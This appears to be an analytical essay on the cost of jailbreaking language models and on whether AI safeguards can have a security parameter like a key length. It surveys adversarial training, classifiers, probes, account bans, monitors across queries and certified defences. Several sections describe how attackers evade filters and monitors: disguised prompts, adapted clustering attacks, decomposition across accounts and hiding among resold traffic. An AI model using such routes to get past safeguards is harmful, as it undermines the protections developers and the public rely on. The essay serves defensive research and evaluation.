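In July 2026, an attacker who wanted help with a cyber task that all four models on FAR.AI's leaderboard could do needed to spend only what it cost to break Grok 4.5, the cheapest of the four to break. Anthropic and OpenAI could not have raised that cost by making their own models harder to break. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* also concludes that the security of the whole group depends on its weakest members.

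Not knowing which model is weakest adds little to the cost of an attack. An attacker can spend equally on each of k models until one breaks, for at most about k times the lowest price. With four models and a lowest price of $58, the limit is about $232, an increase of a factor of four, or 2 bits.

The cap applies only if the weakly protected model is capable enough. Timm and colleagues checked that answers were specific and relevant but not that they were correct, so some of the cheap jailbreaks may have produced poor advice. The UK AI Security Institute found hardly any connection between a model's capability and its protection, with capability accounting for only about 10 per cent of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. It attributes the strength of a model's safeguards mostly to the effort its developer puts into them.

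Open-weight models lower the cap further, because anyone with the weights can remove the trained refusals, which the institute reports is cheap. If an open-weight model can do a task well, the price of jailbreaking a closed model for that task hardly matters.

Strong safeguards on a closed model therefore make attackers work harder mainly on tasks that no weaker model can do yet. That advantage is temporary. F5, a security company, cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months in 2026. The institute had put the gap at four to eight months in its earlier report. It argues that the delay is still useful because it gives governments and companies time to prepare for when the same abilities are cheap and widely available.

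## Whether defenders can raise attack costs faster than their own

Making a language model harder to break usually requires more computing, slows its replies, or causes it to refuse more harmless requests. Strengthening a cipher also adds work for its users, but very little compared with the work it adds for an attacker. AES-256 scrambles each block of text 14 times and AES-128 10 times, so encrypting with the longer key takes about 40 per cent more work, while trying every key takes 2¹²⁸ times as much.

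A single number can describe this exchange. If a change multiplies the defender's cost by d and the attacker's cost by a, then

slope = log a / log d.

At a slope of 1, both costs rise by the same factor, as when a service doubles its prices. Below 1, the attacker's cost grows more slowly than the defender's. Going from AES-128 to AES-256 has a slope of about 264.

### Larger models and adversarial training

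A larger model takes more compute to attack, but also more to use. Between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models that Ehghaghi and colleagues tested, the compute for each reply rises about 14-fold. The slope is about 1.5 for the gradient attack and 1.3 for the template attack, counting the extra steps that attacks needed on the largest model but not the compute for the judge model. Most of the increase in compute for attackers therefore applies to honest users as well.

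Larger models are not reliably harder to attack. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested models from two open families, Pythia and Qwen2.5, with between 7.6 million and 14 billion weights. They turned most of the models into classifiers for tasks such as spotting spam or judging whether a film review was positive, because even the smallest models could do them well. An attack succeeded if it made a model misclassify an example it had previously classified correctly. On film reviews, a gradient attack fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20 per cent of the time. On spam, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion weights was easier to fool than one with 124 million.

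Adversarial training helped much more consistently. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked the current version of the model to produce 200 new examples, added them to a pool, and trained the model on a mix of attacked and ordinary examples. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90 per cent to below 20 per cent, and further rounds brought it below 5 per cent. Accuracy on ordinary examples usually stayed the same or improved.

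Howe and colleagues plotted the compute an attacker needed for a 2 per cent success rate against the compute used for adversarial training, both on logarithmic scales. The slope was below 1 for every model size. If it were 0.5, for example, forcing the attacker to use ten times as much compute would take a hundred times as much adversarial training.

Even when the slope is below 1, the defender can use less compute in total than the attacker, because the developer trains the model against attacks once, while this attacker has to run a new search for each message. In one Pythia test, an attack that used a millionth of the model's original training compute on each message succeeded half the time. Adversarial training that used about as much compute as attacking ten messages cut the success rate to under 10 per cent. However, an attacker who finds a universal jailbreak can also search once and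 use the result many times.

Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training but more compute to reach the same level of protection. As models grew, the compute needed to attack them also rose faster than the compute needed for adversarial training. Howe and colleagues project that if this trend continues, attacking a sufficiently large model will take more compute than training it to resist. That is possible, but the projection comes from classifiers with at most 12 billion weights. The developer would also have to run the larger model for every honest user.

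A bigger problem is that an attacker can switch methods. The adversarial examples in these experiments had the attacker's text at the end of the message. When the text appeared 90 per cent of the way through, large models kept most of their protection and small ones lost more of it. When it appeared at the beginning, no model was reliably protected. Moving the text takes an attacker almost no effort, although the search took more compute when the text was at the beginning.

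### More reasoning before answering

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and an operator can let it write more of them without retraining it. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether longer reasoning made two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini, harder to attack. In many of the experiments, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem while ignoring a marked passage written by the attacker, who tried to make it answer 42 or the right answer plus one. Attacks succeeded more often when the attacker put in more effort, but for any fixed amount of effort, the success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. The results were similar when the attacker planted instructions in a web page that the model was reading.

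These tasks have clear rules, whereas rules about harmful requests often leave room for argument. When another language model had up to 25 attempts to rewrite harmful requests, it succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues think it succeeded because the rewritten requests no longer showed bad intent and asked for information with legitimate uses, so the answers may not have broken the target model's rules. Longer reasoning can help a model apply its rules, but it doesn't add rules for cases they fail to cover.

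Zaremba and colleagues also asked 40 people to attack o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without telling them which level they faced. The attackers kept going until they had 20 successful prompts for each level. The researchers then tried each prompt at the other four levels.

| Level of reasoning | 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
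| Success of prompts developed at other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

People needed about twice as many attempts at the highest level as at the lowest, an increase of one bit. With only 20 successes at each level, the true ratio could be from about 1.1 to 3.9, assuming that each attempt had the same chance of success. Suppose the highest level used ten times as much compute as the lowest. The slope would then be 0.3 if counted in attempts. If the service charged for reasoning, the attacker would pay for twice as many attempts at ten times the price, so the slope counted in money would be 1.3. This is close to the figures for larger models because, in both cases, honest users pay the higher price too.

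Attackers can also interfere with the reasoning. One prompt made o1-mini reason much less than usual, which made it easier to attack. At every level except the lowest, attacks also succeeded more often in the 5 per cent of cases where the model reasoned longest than in typical cases. Zaremba and colleagues suspect that the model was stuck in unproductive loops, and that an attacker could cause such loops on purpose. An operator can at least watch for unusually short or long reasoning.

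The later paper *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found the same benefit in smaller open models, including DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3. But when the attacker could read the reasoning, more of it made the models consistently less safe. This could happen because longer reasoning has more chances to include what the attacker wants. If each sentence had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of including it, ten sentences would include it about 1 per cent of the time and 1,000 sentences 63 per cent of the time. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read its reasoning, so longer reasoning may help people attacking those models.

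*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning adds most protection to models that are already hard to attack. It proposes that reasoning helps more when the parts of an attack resemble something in the model's training data. If so, training a model on attacked examples first would make extra reasoning more effective, but reasoning would still help less against unfamiliar attacks.

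### The gap in capability between attacker and target

In many automated attacks, one language model tries to talk another into answering a harmful request, so it matters which of the two is more capable. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target, with 29 targets in all. They fine-tuned the attacking models so that they wouldn't refuse to take part. The attacker in each pair used up to four methods on 50 harmful requests, with up to 25 attempts per request, and the results count the best method for that pair.

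Panfilov and colleagues measured capability by a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. For an attacker with score A and a target with score T, they defined the gap as

δ = logit(A) − logit(T), where logit(p) = ln[p / (1 − p)].

Across the targets, the median fit for the success rate was

logit(ASR) = 1.73·δ − 0.79.

At equal capability, this gives a success rate of 31 per cent. Doubling the target's odds of a correct answer divides the odds of a successful attack by 2^1.73, or about 3.3. Panfilov and colleagues used the fit to forecast how well people would do against future models, assuming that a human attacker would score 89.8 per cent on the test. The formula gives these values:

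| Target's score | Forecast success rate for a human attacker |
|---|---|
| 80% | 64% |
| 89.8% | 31% |
| 95% | 11% |
| 99% | 0.7% |

These figures suggest that developers would gain protection by improving their models, which they are doing anyway, but attackers can also become more capable by downloading better open-weight models. Under the same formula, an attacker that scores 60 per cent succeeds on about 8 per cent of requests against a target that scores 80 per cent. Once an open model also scores 80 per cent, an attacker using it succeeds on 31 per cent of requests against the same target. Panfilov and colleagues therefore advise developers to retest existing systems whenever a much stronger open model appears. If open models stay a few months behind closed ones, the capability gap between target and attacker can't keep widening in the defender's favour.

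Four early Llama models were much harder to attack than the general trend predicted from their scores, probably because of their safety training. Some of that protection made the models less useful, since the Llama 2 models were known for refusing harmless requests. Later Llama models followed the trend.

Panfilov and colleagues report an R² of 0.83 between a target's capability and the highest attack success rate against it, after leaving out the four early Llama models. By contrast, capability accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in resistance in the UK AI Security Institute's data (an R² of 0.097). Those data compare scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, with resistance to attacks that people had developed in a public competition.

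The two results are compatible. Panfilov and colleagues mostly tested attackers that were language models of limited ability, against targets that ranged from very weak to very strong models. A weak attacker will struggle against a much more capable target. The institute used attacks by people, who share tricks and can exploit weaknesses that have little to do with a model's intelligence. Its result is the better guide for a developer who hopes the next model will be safer simply because it is more capable. The institute also warns that a more capable model can be easier to attack if its safety classifier doesn't keep up, because the attacker and the model may be able to communicate in a language or code the classifier can't read.

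### What safety classifiers cost

A safety classifier adds much less compute to a reply than a larger model or longer reasoning does. Sharma and colleagues report that the practical version of their classifiers added 23.7 per cent to the compute for running the model, or about 0.3 bits. On a set of jailbreaks kept out of training, the classifiers cut the share that got through from 86 per cent to under 5 per cent, at least a 17-fold reduction, or about 4 bits. The slope is therefore about 13 for an attacker who draws from that set.

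The classifiers also burden honest users by refusing some harmless requests. They raised the share of refused queries by 0.38 percentage points, or about 1 query in 260. On a service that handles a billion queries a day, that would be 3.8 million extra refusals a day. Some of those requests may have been harmful, so this is an upper limit on the number of extra mistaken refusals.

The four designs that Cunningham and colleagues compared in 2026 show how far engineering reduced these costs.

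| Design | Compute, relative to the oldest design | Share of real queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for input and output | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first, stronger one for suspicious cases | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final system, with a probe inside the model | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The compute column excludes the compute used by the model that the classifiers protect. If the oldest design added 23.7 per cent to that model's compute, as in the 2025 tests, the final system would add about 0.8 per cent. Most of the reduction comes from the probe, which uses numbers that the main model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion weights would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion weights.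 In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe passed 5.5 per cent of exchanges to the classifier that needs more compute.

The refusal rate fell from the 2025 figure of 0.38 per cent to 0.05 per cent. Only a small part of that fall came from the new design, because the oldest design in the table already had a refusal rate of 0.073 per cent. The two trials also covered different traffic and topics.

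The defender's costs fell sharply while successful attacks became no more common, and probably became rarer. This gain came from better engineering, which a developer can't repeat at will. A developer can make a classifier's blocking threshold stricter, but the classifier then refuses more harmless requests. One prototype refused 44 per cent of ordinary traffic.

Adding classifiers helps much more when their mistakes are independent. If each independently missed 1 attack in 20, two would miss 1 in 400 and five would miss 1 in 3.2 million, while compute and mistaken refusals would grow only in proportion to the number of classifiers. But classifiers with similar training tend to miss the same attacks. Cunningham and colleagues found that combining two separate classifiers reduced successful attacks only modestly. Combining a classifier with a probe worked much better because their scores were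 less closely correlated. To keep multiplying the attacker's work, a developer would need many different kinds of detector, and an attacker could still search for inputs that fool all of them.

### Limiting the number of attempts

A defender can also limit how often an attacker may try, without changing the model. A cash machine does this when it keeps a card after three wrong PINs. The same four-digit PIN would hardly protect a file, because a thief who copied the file could try every PIN on a computer. The limit lets the bank protect accounts without asking customers to remember a longer number. But it applies to each card separately, so a thief with thousands of stolen cards could expect to guess the PIN for about one in every 3,300.

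Accounts on a chat service can play the part of cards. Suppose an attack needs 600,000 queries, slightly fewer than the automated search against Anthropic's classifiers used, and the operator bans an account after its classifier has flagged 100 queries. If the classifier flags every query, the attacker needs

600,000 / 100 = 6,000 accounts.

If it flags only half the queries, 3,000 accounts are enough. This assumes that bans are immediate, that the operator can't link the accounts to one another, and that the attacker can continue the search from a new account without losing progress.

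At the price of that search, 600,000 queries cost about $300. The 6,000 accounts add $6,000 if a new account costs $1, or $120,000 if it costs $20. The higher price makes the attack about 400 times as expensive, a gain of nearly 9 bits. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, repeated flags would probably have led to bans on ordinary accounts.

An honest user whose queries trigger a flag 0.05 per cent of the time would send 200,000 queries on average before reaching 100 flags. At 50 queries a day, that takes 11 years. A biologist who sends as many queries but triggers a flag on 2 per cent of them would reach the limit in 100 days. If the operator lowered the limit to 10 flags, the attacker would need ten times as many accounts, but the biologist would be banned after ten days. A high limit therefore makes attacks harder with little harm to most honest users,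 but lowering it further increases the attacker's work and the rate of bans for users like the biologist by the same factor, which is a slope of 1.

Resold access weakens the limit. A reseller may send many customers' queries through the same accounts, so a ban also cuts off people who did nothing wrong. If the operator instead bans accounts only when the classifier has flagged more than 1 per cent of their queries, an attacker can hide among the reseller's other customers. Hiding 600,000 flagged queries would take about 60 million queries in total, which is a lot for one person but not for a large reseller. An attacker can also buy stolen accounts, which already have a history of normal use.

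Identity checks make extra accounts harder to get. Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* proposes a separate service for users who need a model with advanced knowledge of biology. They would submit identification such as a passport, and might pay five times the normal price. Getting 6,000 passports accepted is much harder than opening 6,000 email accounts, and the police could trace an attacker who used a real passport. Honest biologists would give up some privacy and pay more, but the great majority of users would be unaffected.

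Account limits don't protect an open-weight model, because anyone who runs it on their own hardware can try any number of inputs.

### Monitoring across many queries

An operator who can't tell which accounts belong to the same attacker can still look for similar queries across all of them. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) describes a monitor that does this while the service is running. After an ordinary monitor scores each request for suspicion, the new one collects related requests from other accounts and evaluates them together. For about 99 per cent of queries, the delay stayed close to that of an ordinary monitor, so honest users face little extra delay. However, the operator has to keep and compare records of everyone's traffic.

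Such a monitor works well against attackers who don't expect it. Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026) tested one in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*. Their software grouped queries with similar meanings, and once a group had five members, a language model read a sample and decided whether to block the group. They ran two automated attacks on 35 harmful requests. Each attack learned only whether the defence had blocked a query.

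| Attack | Success against a classifier that reads one query at a time | Success with monitoring across queries |
|---|---|---|
| Search of up to 250,000 queries per request | 77% | 0% |
| Search of up to 9,600 queries per request | 80% | 9% |

Once the monitor had blocked the relevant groups, it blocked every further query. This stopped the searches, because the responses no longer showed whether one attempt was better than another.

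When Sabolić and colleagues adapted the attacks to the monitor, success rates rose to between 97 and 100 per cent. Such a monitor has to group an attack's queries together and then recognise the group as an attack, and the adapted attacks made it fail at one task or the other. A further attack aimed to make the monitor block groups that also contained honest users' queries, much as a vandal could lock a bank customer out by entering three wrong PINs. If that happens often enough, the operator may have to switch the monitor off.

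These results probably overstate how easy the monitor is to defeat in practice. In one of the adapted attacks, Sabolić and colleagues let the attacker use the defender's settings for grouping queries, to test the worst case. They also counted an attack as successful if the defence let the request through, without checking whether a model would then give a useful answer. But once one attacker has adapted the method, others can reuse it.

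*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) identifies a more basic limit. An attacker can split a harmful task into harmless questions and combine the answers. If the questions come from separate accounts, the traffic may be identical to that of several unrelated people each asking one question. A monitor that sees only the traffic must treat both cases alike, so it either blocks the honest users or lets the attacker through. Information about who is behind each account could resolve this, though better software can't.

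### Removing dangerous knowledge

All the defences so far leave the dangerous knowledge in the model and make it harder to extract. Developers can instead remove the relevant documents from the training data, so that the model never learns it. This lowers the best result that any search can achieve. If a harmful output counts only when it is correct, and no input leads the model to a correct answer, then every elicitation probability is close to zero. More attempts, better feedback or access to the weights won't help the attacker find such an input. (An attacker could put the answer in the input and ask the model to repeat it, but would learn nothing new.)

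Even an imperfect filter can matter for long procedures. Suppose a procedure has 20 steps and the model gets each one right 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The whole answer is then right 36 per cent of the time. If missing knowledge lowers the accuracy on each step to 70 per cent, the whole answer is right only about once in 1,250 attempts, and a novice wouldn't know which attempt was right.

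The UK AI Security Institute describes early evidence that removing some harmful sources from the training data can prevent a model from learning dangerous skills while preserving harmless ones. It adds that nobody yet knows how precise or effective this can be in practice. Panfilov and colleagues describe attempts to remove knowledge after training as unsuccessful.

A developer pays to filter training data once per model, however many people use the model. Filtering also protects open-weight models, for which bans, monitors and classifiers do little. Its main continuing drawback is that honest users also lose the filtered knowledge. Redwood Research proposes limiting this loss by leaving biology out of the general model and adding it back by fine-tuning a second version for approved users.

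The same proposal shows a weakness of filtering, because if a developer can restore the knowledge by fine-tuning, so can anyone else who has the model's weights and the missing documents. The attacker would have to work out which documents matter and find them, which is harder than removing a trained refusal but still possible. An attacker might also put the documents in the model's input, or let the model search the web for them. A very capable model might infer some of the missing facts from the data it was trained on.

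Filtering also works much better against some dangers than others. Detailed knowledge about a particular pathogen appears in a limited number of documents, and most users never need it. But writing malicious software takes largely the same skills as writing and repairing ordinary software, so a developer couldn't remove those skills without ruining the model as a programming tool.

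## Whether a language model can have a security parameter

A developer who uses AES can switch to a longer key and know roughly how much work that adds for every attacker. To have the same assurance about a language model, the developer would need a setting that meets five conditions:

- The developer can choose its value.
- Raising it adds little to the cost of honest use.
- Raising it adds far more to the cost of an attack.
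- The claim about attack cost covers every attacker within a stated budget, including those who use methods nobody has invented yet.
- There is good reason to believe the claim. Cryptographers accept either a reduction, which is a proof that anyone who broke the system could also solve a problem that mathematicians believe is hard, or a long record of skilled people trying in public and failing.

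Measuring one model cannot show how the work an attack takes grows. If experts need 40 hours to break the model, nobody can tell from that figure what the developer would have to change to make it 80. To find out, the developer would have to build the system at several settings and have the same testers attack each version.

### The existing measures

The natural probability of a harmful output looks like a key length when written in bits, and the developer has some control over it through training. But making harmful outputs rarer in ordinary use doesn't necessarily make an attack harder, since an attacker who already knows a bad input doesn't have to search for one.

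Evaluators measure the exponent of the sampling curve by varying the attacker's effort while keeping the defence fixed, so the exponent does not show what a stronger defence would achieve. Nobody has found a setting that controls the exponent, and it applies only to attackers who repeat one method without learning from the replies.

The compute needed to break half of a set of requests is at least a measure of work, and it changes with the size of the model, which the developer chooses. But as the model grows, the compute honest users need rises nearly as fast as the compute attackers need. Each figure also applies to only one attack, and another attack may need far less compute. Ehghaghi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test attacks designed against a particular defence.

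A developer can reduce the bits leaked per query by hiding token probabilities and reasoning, and most honest users would hardly notice. The developer can hide little beyond that, because any service that answers queries reveals whether it blocked each one, and Davies and colleagues' search needed no other feedback.

Expert hours come closest to the work factor of a real attack, but they result from the defence, and a developer can't set them in advance to, say, 100 hours. Developers also update models too often for a long record of failed attacks to build up.

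None of the five measures qualifies as a security parameter, and a public chat service makes it hard for any measure to qualify. Encryption can burden attackers far more than users because users have a key and attackers don't. A chat service gives both the same access and has to tell them apart by what they write. Many other security problems are like this. Schneier (2026), in *The Intersection of Encryption and AI*, reprints part of a 2010 column that called cryptography "singularly ill-suited" to most network security problems, including viruses and the theft of credit card numbers.

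A key can still protect a model that the public doesn't use. If approved users of a separate biology model, like the one Redwood Research proposes, log in with a random 128-bit code, the code's length is a true security parameter against outsiders who try to guess it. The code doesn't stop an approved user with bad intentions or someone who steals a code.

### A setting that would qualify if its assumption held

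One published defence has a setting that behaves like a key length on paper. SmoothLLM makes N copies of a prompt, changes some characters at random in each, runs the model on all of them and follows the majority. Let α be the chance that an altered copy of the attacker's prompt fails to jailbreak the model. In the proof given in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), the defence holds if at least half the copies fail, which has probability

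Σ C(N, t)·αᵗ·(1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed over t from N/2 (rounded up) to N.

The table gives the chance that the defence fails, calculated from this formula.

| Copies | α = 0.8 | α = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6% | 63% |
| 20 | 0.06% | 76% |
| 100 | About 5 in a trillion | 97% |

With α = 0.8, an attacker who kept resending the prompt would need about 160 attempts on average against 10 copies and about 200 billion against 100. The defender's work rises only tenfold, so the slope is about 9, and it increases as N grows. If α always exceeded one half by some fixed margin, N would meet the first three conditions.

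But the attacker chooses the prompt, and therefore α. If the prompt still works after most random changes, α falls below a half and every extra copy makes the defence worse. The certificate rules this out by assuming that an attack always fails once k or more of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that this assumption rarely holds in practice. For one gradient attack and one attack that rewords requests, success declined gradually as more characters changed.

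The paper replaces the assumption with a weaker one, that an attack fails with probability at least 1 − ε after k changes. This is more realistic, but a developer has to estimate ε from known attacks. Language models, like people, can read a sentence with several typing errors, so an attack that depends on the meaning of a request may well still work after changes that would disable one that depends on a string of odd characters.

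The number of stacked classifiers fails as a security parameter for a similar reason, since their mistakes are not independent.

### What a robustness certificate covers

Certified robustness is the nearest thing to a proof of security for a language model. A certificate for text guarantees that replacing up to d tokens in a particular input cannot change a detector's decision. The guarantee does not depend on how the attacker searches, so it holds even against an attacker with unlimited computing power.

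Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, derive certificates for detectors that read randomly altered copies of the input. The simplest case hides each token with probability β. Let g(x) be the detector's average score for a harmful request x, between 0 and 1, and suppose the attacker replaces d tokens to make x′. With probability βᵈ, the random hiding covers all d of them, and the detector then sees exactly what it would have seen without the attack. The attack can therefore lower the average score by at most 1 − βᵈ:

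g(x′) ≥ g(x) − (1 − βᵈ).

Suppose the detector blocks anything that scores 0.5 or more, β is 0.9, and a harmful request scores 0.95. After five token replacements, the score is still at least 0.54. After six, the lower bound falls to 0.48, so the certificate covers up to five replacements. For a request of 50 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about three trillion ways to replace two tokens, and the certificate guarantees that the detector blocks all of them, without any testing.

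This leaves honest users worse off because the detector has to classify each copy from a tenth of its text. Covering 50 replacements would require hiding 98.6 per cent of the tokens, even if the detector always scored harmful requests at 1.

The certificates that Chen and colleagues obtained are small compared with the 20 tokens that gradient attacks commonly add. On a standard set of harmful requests, a detector based on GPT-4o had an average certificate of 2.02 replaced tokens. A detector based on Llama 3 8B reached 6.41 when the attacker could only change text added at the end.

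Chen and colleagues also found that a failed attack can be poor evidence of security. A strong attack with full access to three open models reduced the success rate of most of the non-random defences they tested to zero. Defences that altered the input at random appeared to work 62 to 88 per cent of the time. They consider those figures far too optimistic, because randomness disrupts the attacker's search without removing the inputs that would succeed.

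More recent work has made defences less disruptive for honest users. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, trained a model to handle missing text. Their defence cut the success rate of gradient attacks on Llama 3 from 84.2 to 1.2 per cent. It scored 94.1 per cent for usefulness on harmless requests, compared with 74.3 per cent for older defences that alter characters. Its guarantee still covers only a limited number of changed tokens.

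Larger certificates can force a detector to block harmless requests, because changing one word can make a harmful request harmless. "How do I poison a guest?" and "How do I poison a rat?" differ by one word, so a detector that blocks the first with a certificate for one replaced word must also block the second. A certificate covers every attacker who changes no more than a set number of tokens, but real attackers don't have to stay within that limit and can reword the whole request in a few seconds.

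### When a hard problem helps the attacker

Encryption uses a computationally hard problem to protect a defender's message. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) shows that a hard problem can also protect an attacker's message from a safety classifier, called a filter in the paper. The main theorem concerns a filter that reads prompts before they reach the model and runs much faster than the model. The developer may train the filter by querying the model, but the filter can't see the model's weights when it is in use.

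The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. Anyone can make such a puzzle quickly, but solving it takes a set number of sequential steps, however many computers work on it. If such puzzles exist, then for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there is a language model and a way to generate prompts that make it produce harmful outputs, such that no filter much faster than the model can tell those prompts from the harmless ones. The attacker and the model need no shared secret.

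Here the attacker controls the security parameter, which is the number of steps in the puzzle. Adding steps takes the attacker very little extra work but greatly increases the work of seeing through the puzzle. The attacker can't add steps without limit, though, because the model also has to solve the puzzle.

The theorem described in Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) is narrower than the article suggests in two ways. The article presents it as covering any safety system that uses less computing than the model, but the first restriction is the size of that gap. If the model takes t steps in sequence, the theorem typically covers filters that take up to about t^ε steps, for some ε between 0 and 1. With a million steps and ε = 0.5, the limit is a thousand steps. For the same model, a filter that took a tenth as many steps would be covered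 only if ε were at least 0.83.

The theorem also proves only that some model has this weakness, not that any particular service does. In an earlier version of the paper, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) concede that the model in the proof may behave in a contrived way. They reply that contrived weaknesses have mattered before. In 2016 somebody stole more than $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts that experts had regarded as a theoretical curiosity. They also argue that a filter imposed by an outside body, such as a regulator, should work for every model, and the theorem does rule out a guarantee of that kind.

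The 2025 version also uses weaker assumptions to prove results against much more powerful filters. Those results require the model to cooperate with the attacker through a cryptographic key, so they apply mainly to a model that somebody has deliberately sabotaged.

Experiments suggest that the gap in power matters in practice too. Ball and colleagues ran 1,097 known jailbreak prompts through Llama Guard 2, a filter with 8 billion weights, which let 34 per cent through. When they disguised the prompts so that reading them took extra computation, it let through 66 to 88 per cent, depending on the disguise. A smaller filter, ShieldGemma, let through 79 per cent of the undisguised prompts and 78 to 92 per cent of the disguised ones. Both filters date from 2024 and are weak by current standards, and the disguises were far simpler than a time-lock puzzle. Quanta Magazine describes a related attack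 by Jaiden Fairoze and colleagues that worked on Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok.

A second theorem covers filters that read the model's output, even filters with more computing power than the model. But it defines harm by a test that the filter can't run and that may take far longer than the filter has. Ball and colleagues note that if harmful outputs are easy to recognise, a filter for them is trivial to build. Their example of an output that is hard to recognise as harmful is a business plan that saves money by quietly excluding certain kinds of customers. The theorem therefore gives little help to a novice who wants plain instructions, because a filter can read them too. It matters more when the harm appears only later, or when the user is willing to do a lot of computation to decode the answer.

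Neither theorem covers a probe that reads the main model's internal state, like the one in Anthropic's latest system. If the model has already decoded a disguised prompt, the probe may be able to detect the hidden request from numbers the model computes anyway. Ball and colleagues conclude that safe filtering requires access to the model's internals and about as much computing as the model uses. A probe gets both with little extra computing. Probes are therefore a promising way around the theorem, but nobody has proved that they work against every attacker. According to Ball and colleagues, the attack by Fairoze's group also got past the refusals trained into the models, so a check inside the model can fail too, perhaps because it happens before the model has decoded the request.

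### How much protection is enough

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) doubt that the field can measure its progress. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, they compare jailbreaks with an older problem, in which an attacker makes small changes to an image so that a classifier mislabels it. A typical rule lets the attacker change each pixel by at most 8 parts in 255, and success means a wrong label. Even with rules this clear, researchers have worked on the image problem for a decade without solving it. Jailbreak research has no formal definition of a harmful answer and no limit on what an attacker may type, and companies update the target models without notice.

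A serious objection to any claim of a security parameter is that a cryptographic game needs a rule for deciding who has won, and "the model said something harmful" is not precise enough. Using another language model as the judge can make the problem worse. Rando and colleagues point out that a defence could run the same judge internally and withhold everything it flags, which would earn a perfect score without making the system safe.

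They also consider the objection that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image attacks, because a model should never give instructions for a bomb, whatever the context. They answer that a model can reveal the same knowledge in many forms, including as answers to a series of harmless questions. Another objection is that newer models are harder to attack. They accept that this may be true on average but see hardly any improvement in the worst case, since most models still fail under attack.

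Later evidence partly supports this critique, since the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested. But its experts needed about 40 times as long to jailbreak one system as another, and a difference that large is worth measuring even if nobody can define harm in general. FAR.AI's ranking also held when its definitions changed. The critique is therefore strongest against broad claims of safety and weaker against comparisons on a fixed set of questions. Rando and colleagues themselves recommend that scientific work focus on narrow, well-defined problems.

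Ehghaghi and colleagues set a lower standard, under which a developer can fall short of perfect robustness as long as attacks cost enough to deter realistic attackers. This works for crimes committed for money, provided the calculation accounts for reuse of the same jailbreak. Suppose a jailbreak costs $10,000 to discover and five cents for each successful use, and each use brings in $1 for a fraudster. The fraudster breaks even after about 10,500 uses, so the fraud is unprofitable if the developer reliably blocks jailbreaks before then. This reasoning doesn't work for someone who wants to kill many people, because nobody knows what that person would be willing to pay.

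Others, including the institute, value safeguards because they delay misuse. The safeguards then need to last only until society has prepared, or until weaker models can do the same task. Cryptographers accept similar time limits. For example, NIST approves 112-bit security for new data only until 2030. But a search that takes 7 hours delays a skilled attacker by about a day. A delay of months has to come from something else, such as a shortage of skilled attackers, quick patches or bans that interrupt the search.

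### A rating like those for safes

Safe makers have never had a security parameter either. They can add steel, but they cannot prove how long a burglar will take to cut through it. Instead, they rely on ratings from tests in which skilled people try to break in with listed tools. ULSE's *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2011), also known as UL 687, defines classes such as TL-15, TL-30 and TRTL-60X6. TL stands for ordinary tools, TR for cutting torches, and the number is how many minutes the safe must resist attack. "X6" means the testers may attack the body of the safe as well as the door.

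When a safe is tested for a rating, the clock runs only while a tool is touching the safe, so a real burglary takes much longer, according to the retailer Safe and Vault Store. For a TL-30 rating, two testers get 30 minutes and may use power saws and abrasive cutting wheels, according to American Security Safes' *A TL Rated Safe Guide*. The guide adds that insurers may require a safe with a TL rating for some levels of cover.

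The European standard, reproduced in Standards Malaysia's *Secure storage units* (2014), describes the test in more detail. The testers study the manufacturer's drawings and choose the tools and plan of attack they think will give the lowest score. Each tool has a basic value, which reflects how hard it is to obtain and use, and a coefficient for each minute of use, which reflects how likely its noise or smoke is to attract attention. A tool with a basic value of 10 and a coefficient of 5 would score 50 resistance units after 8 minutes (10 + 5 × 8). A Grade I safe must withstand at least 50 units before the testers gain complete access, and a Grade X safe must withstand at least 1,350.

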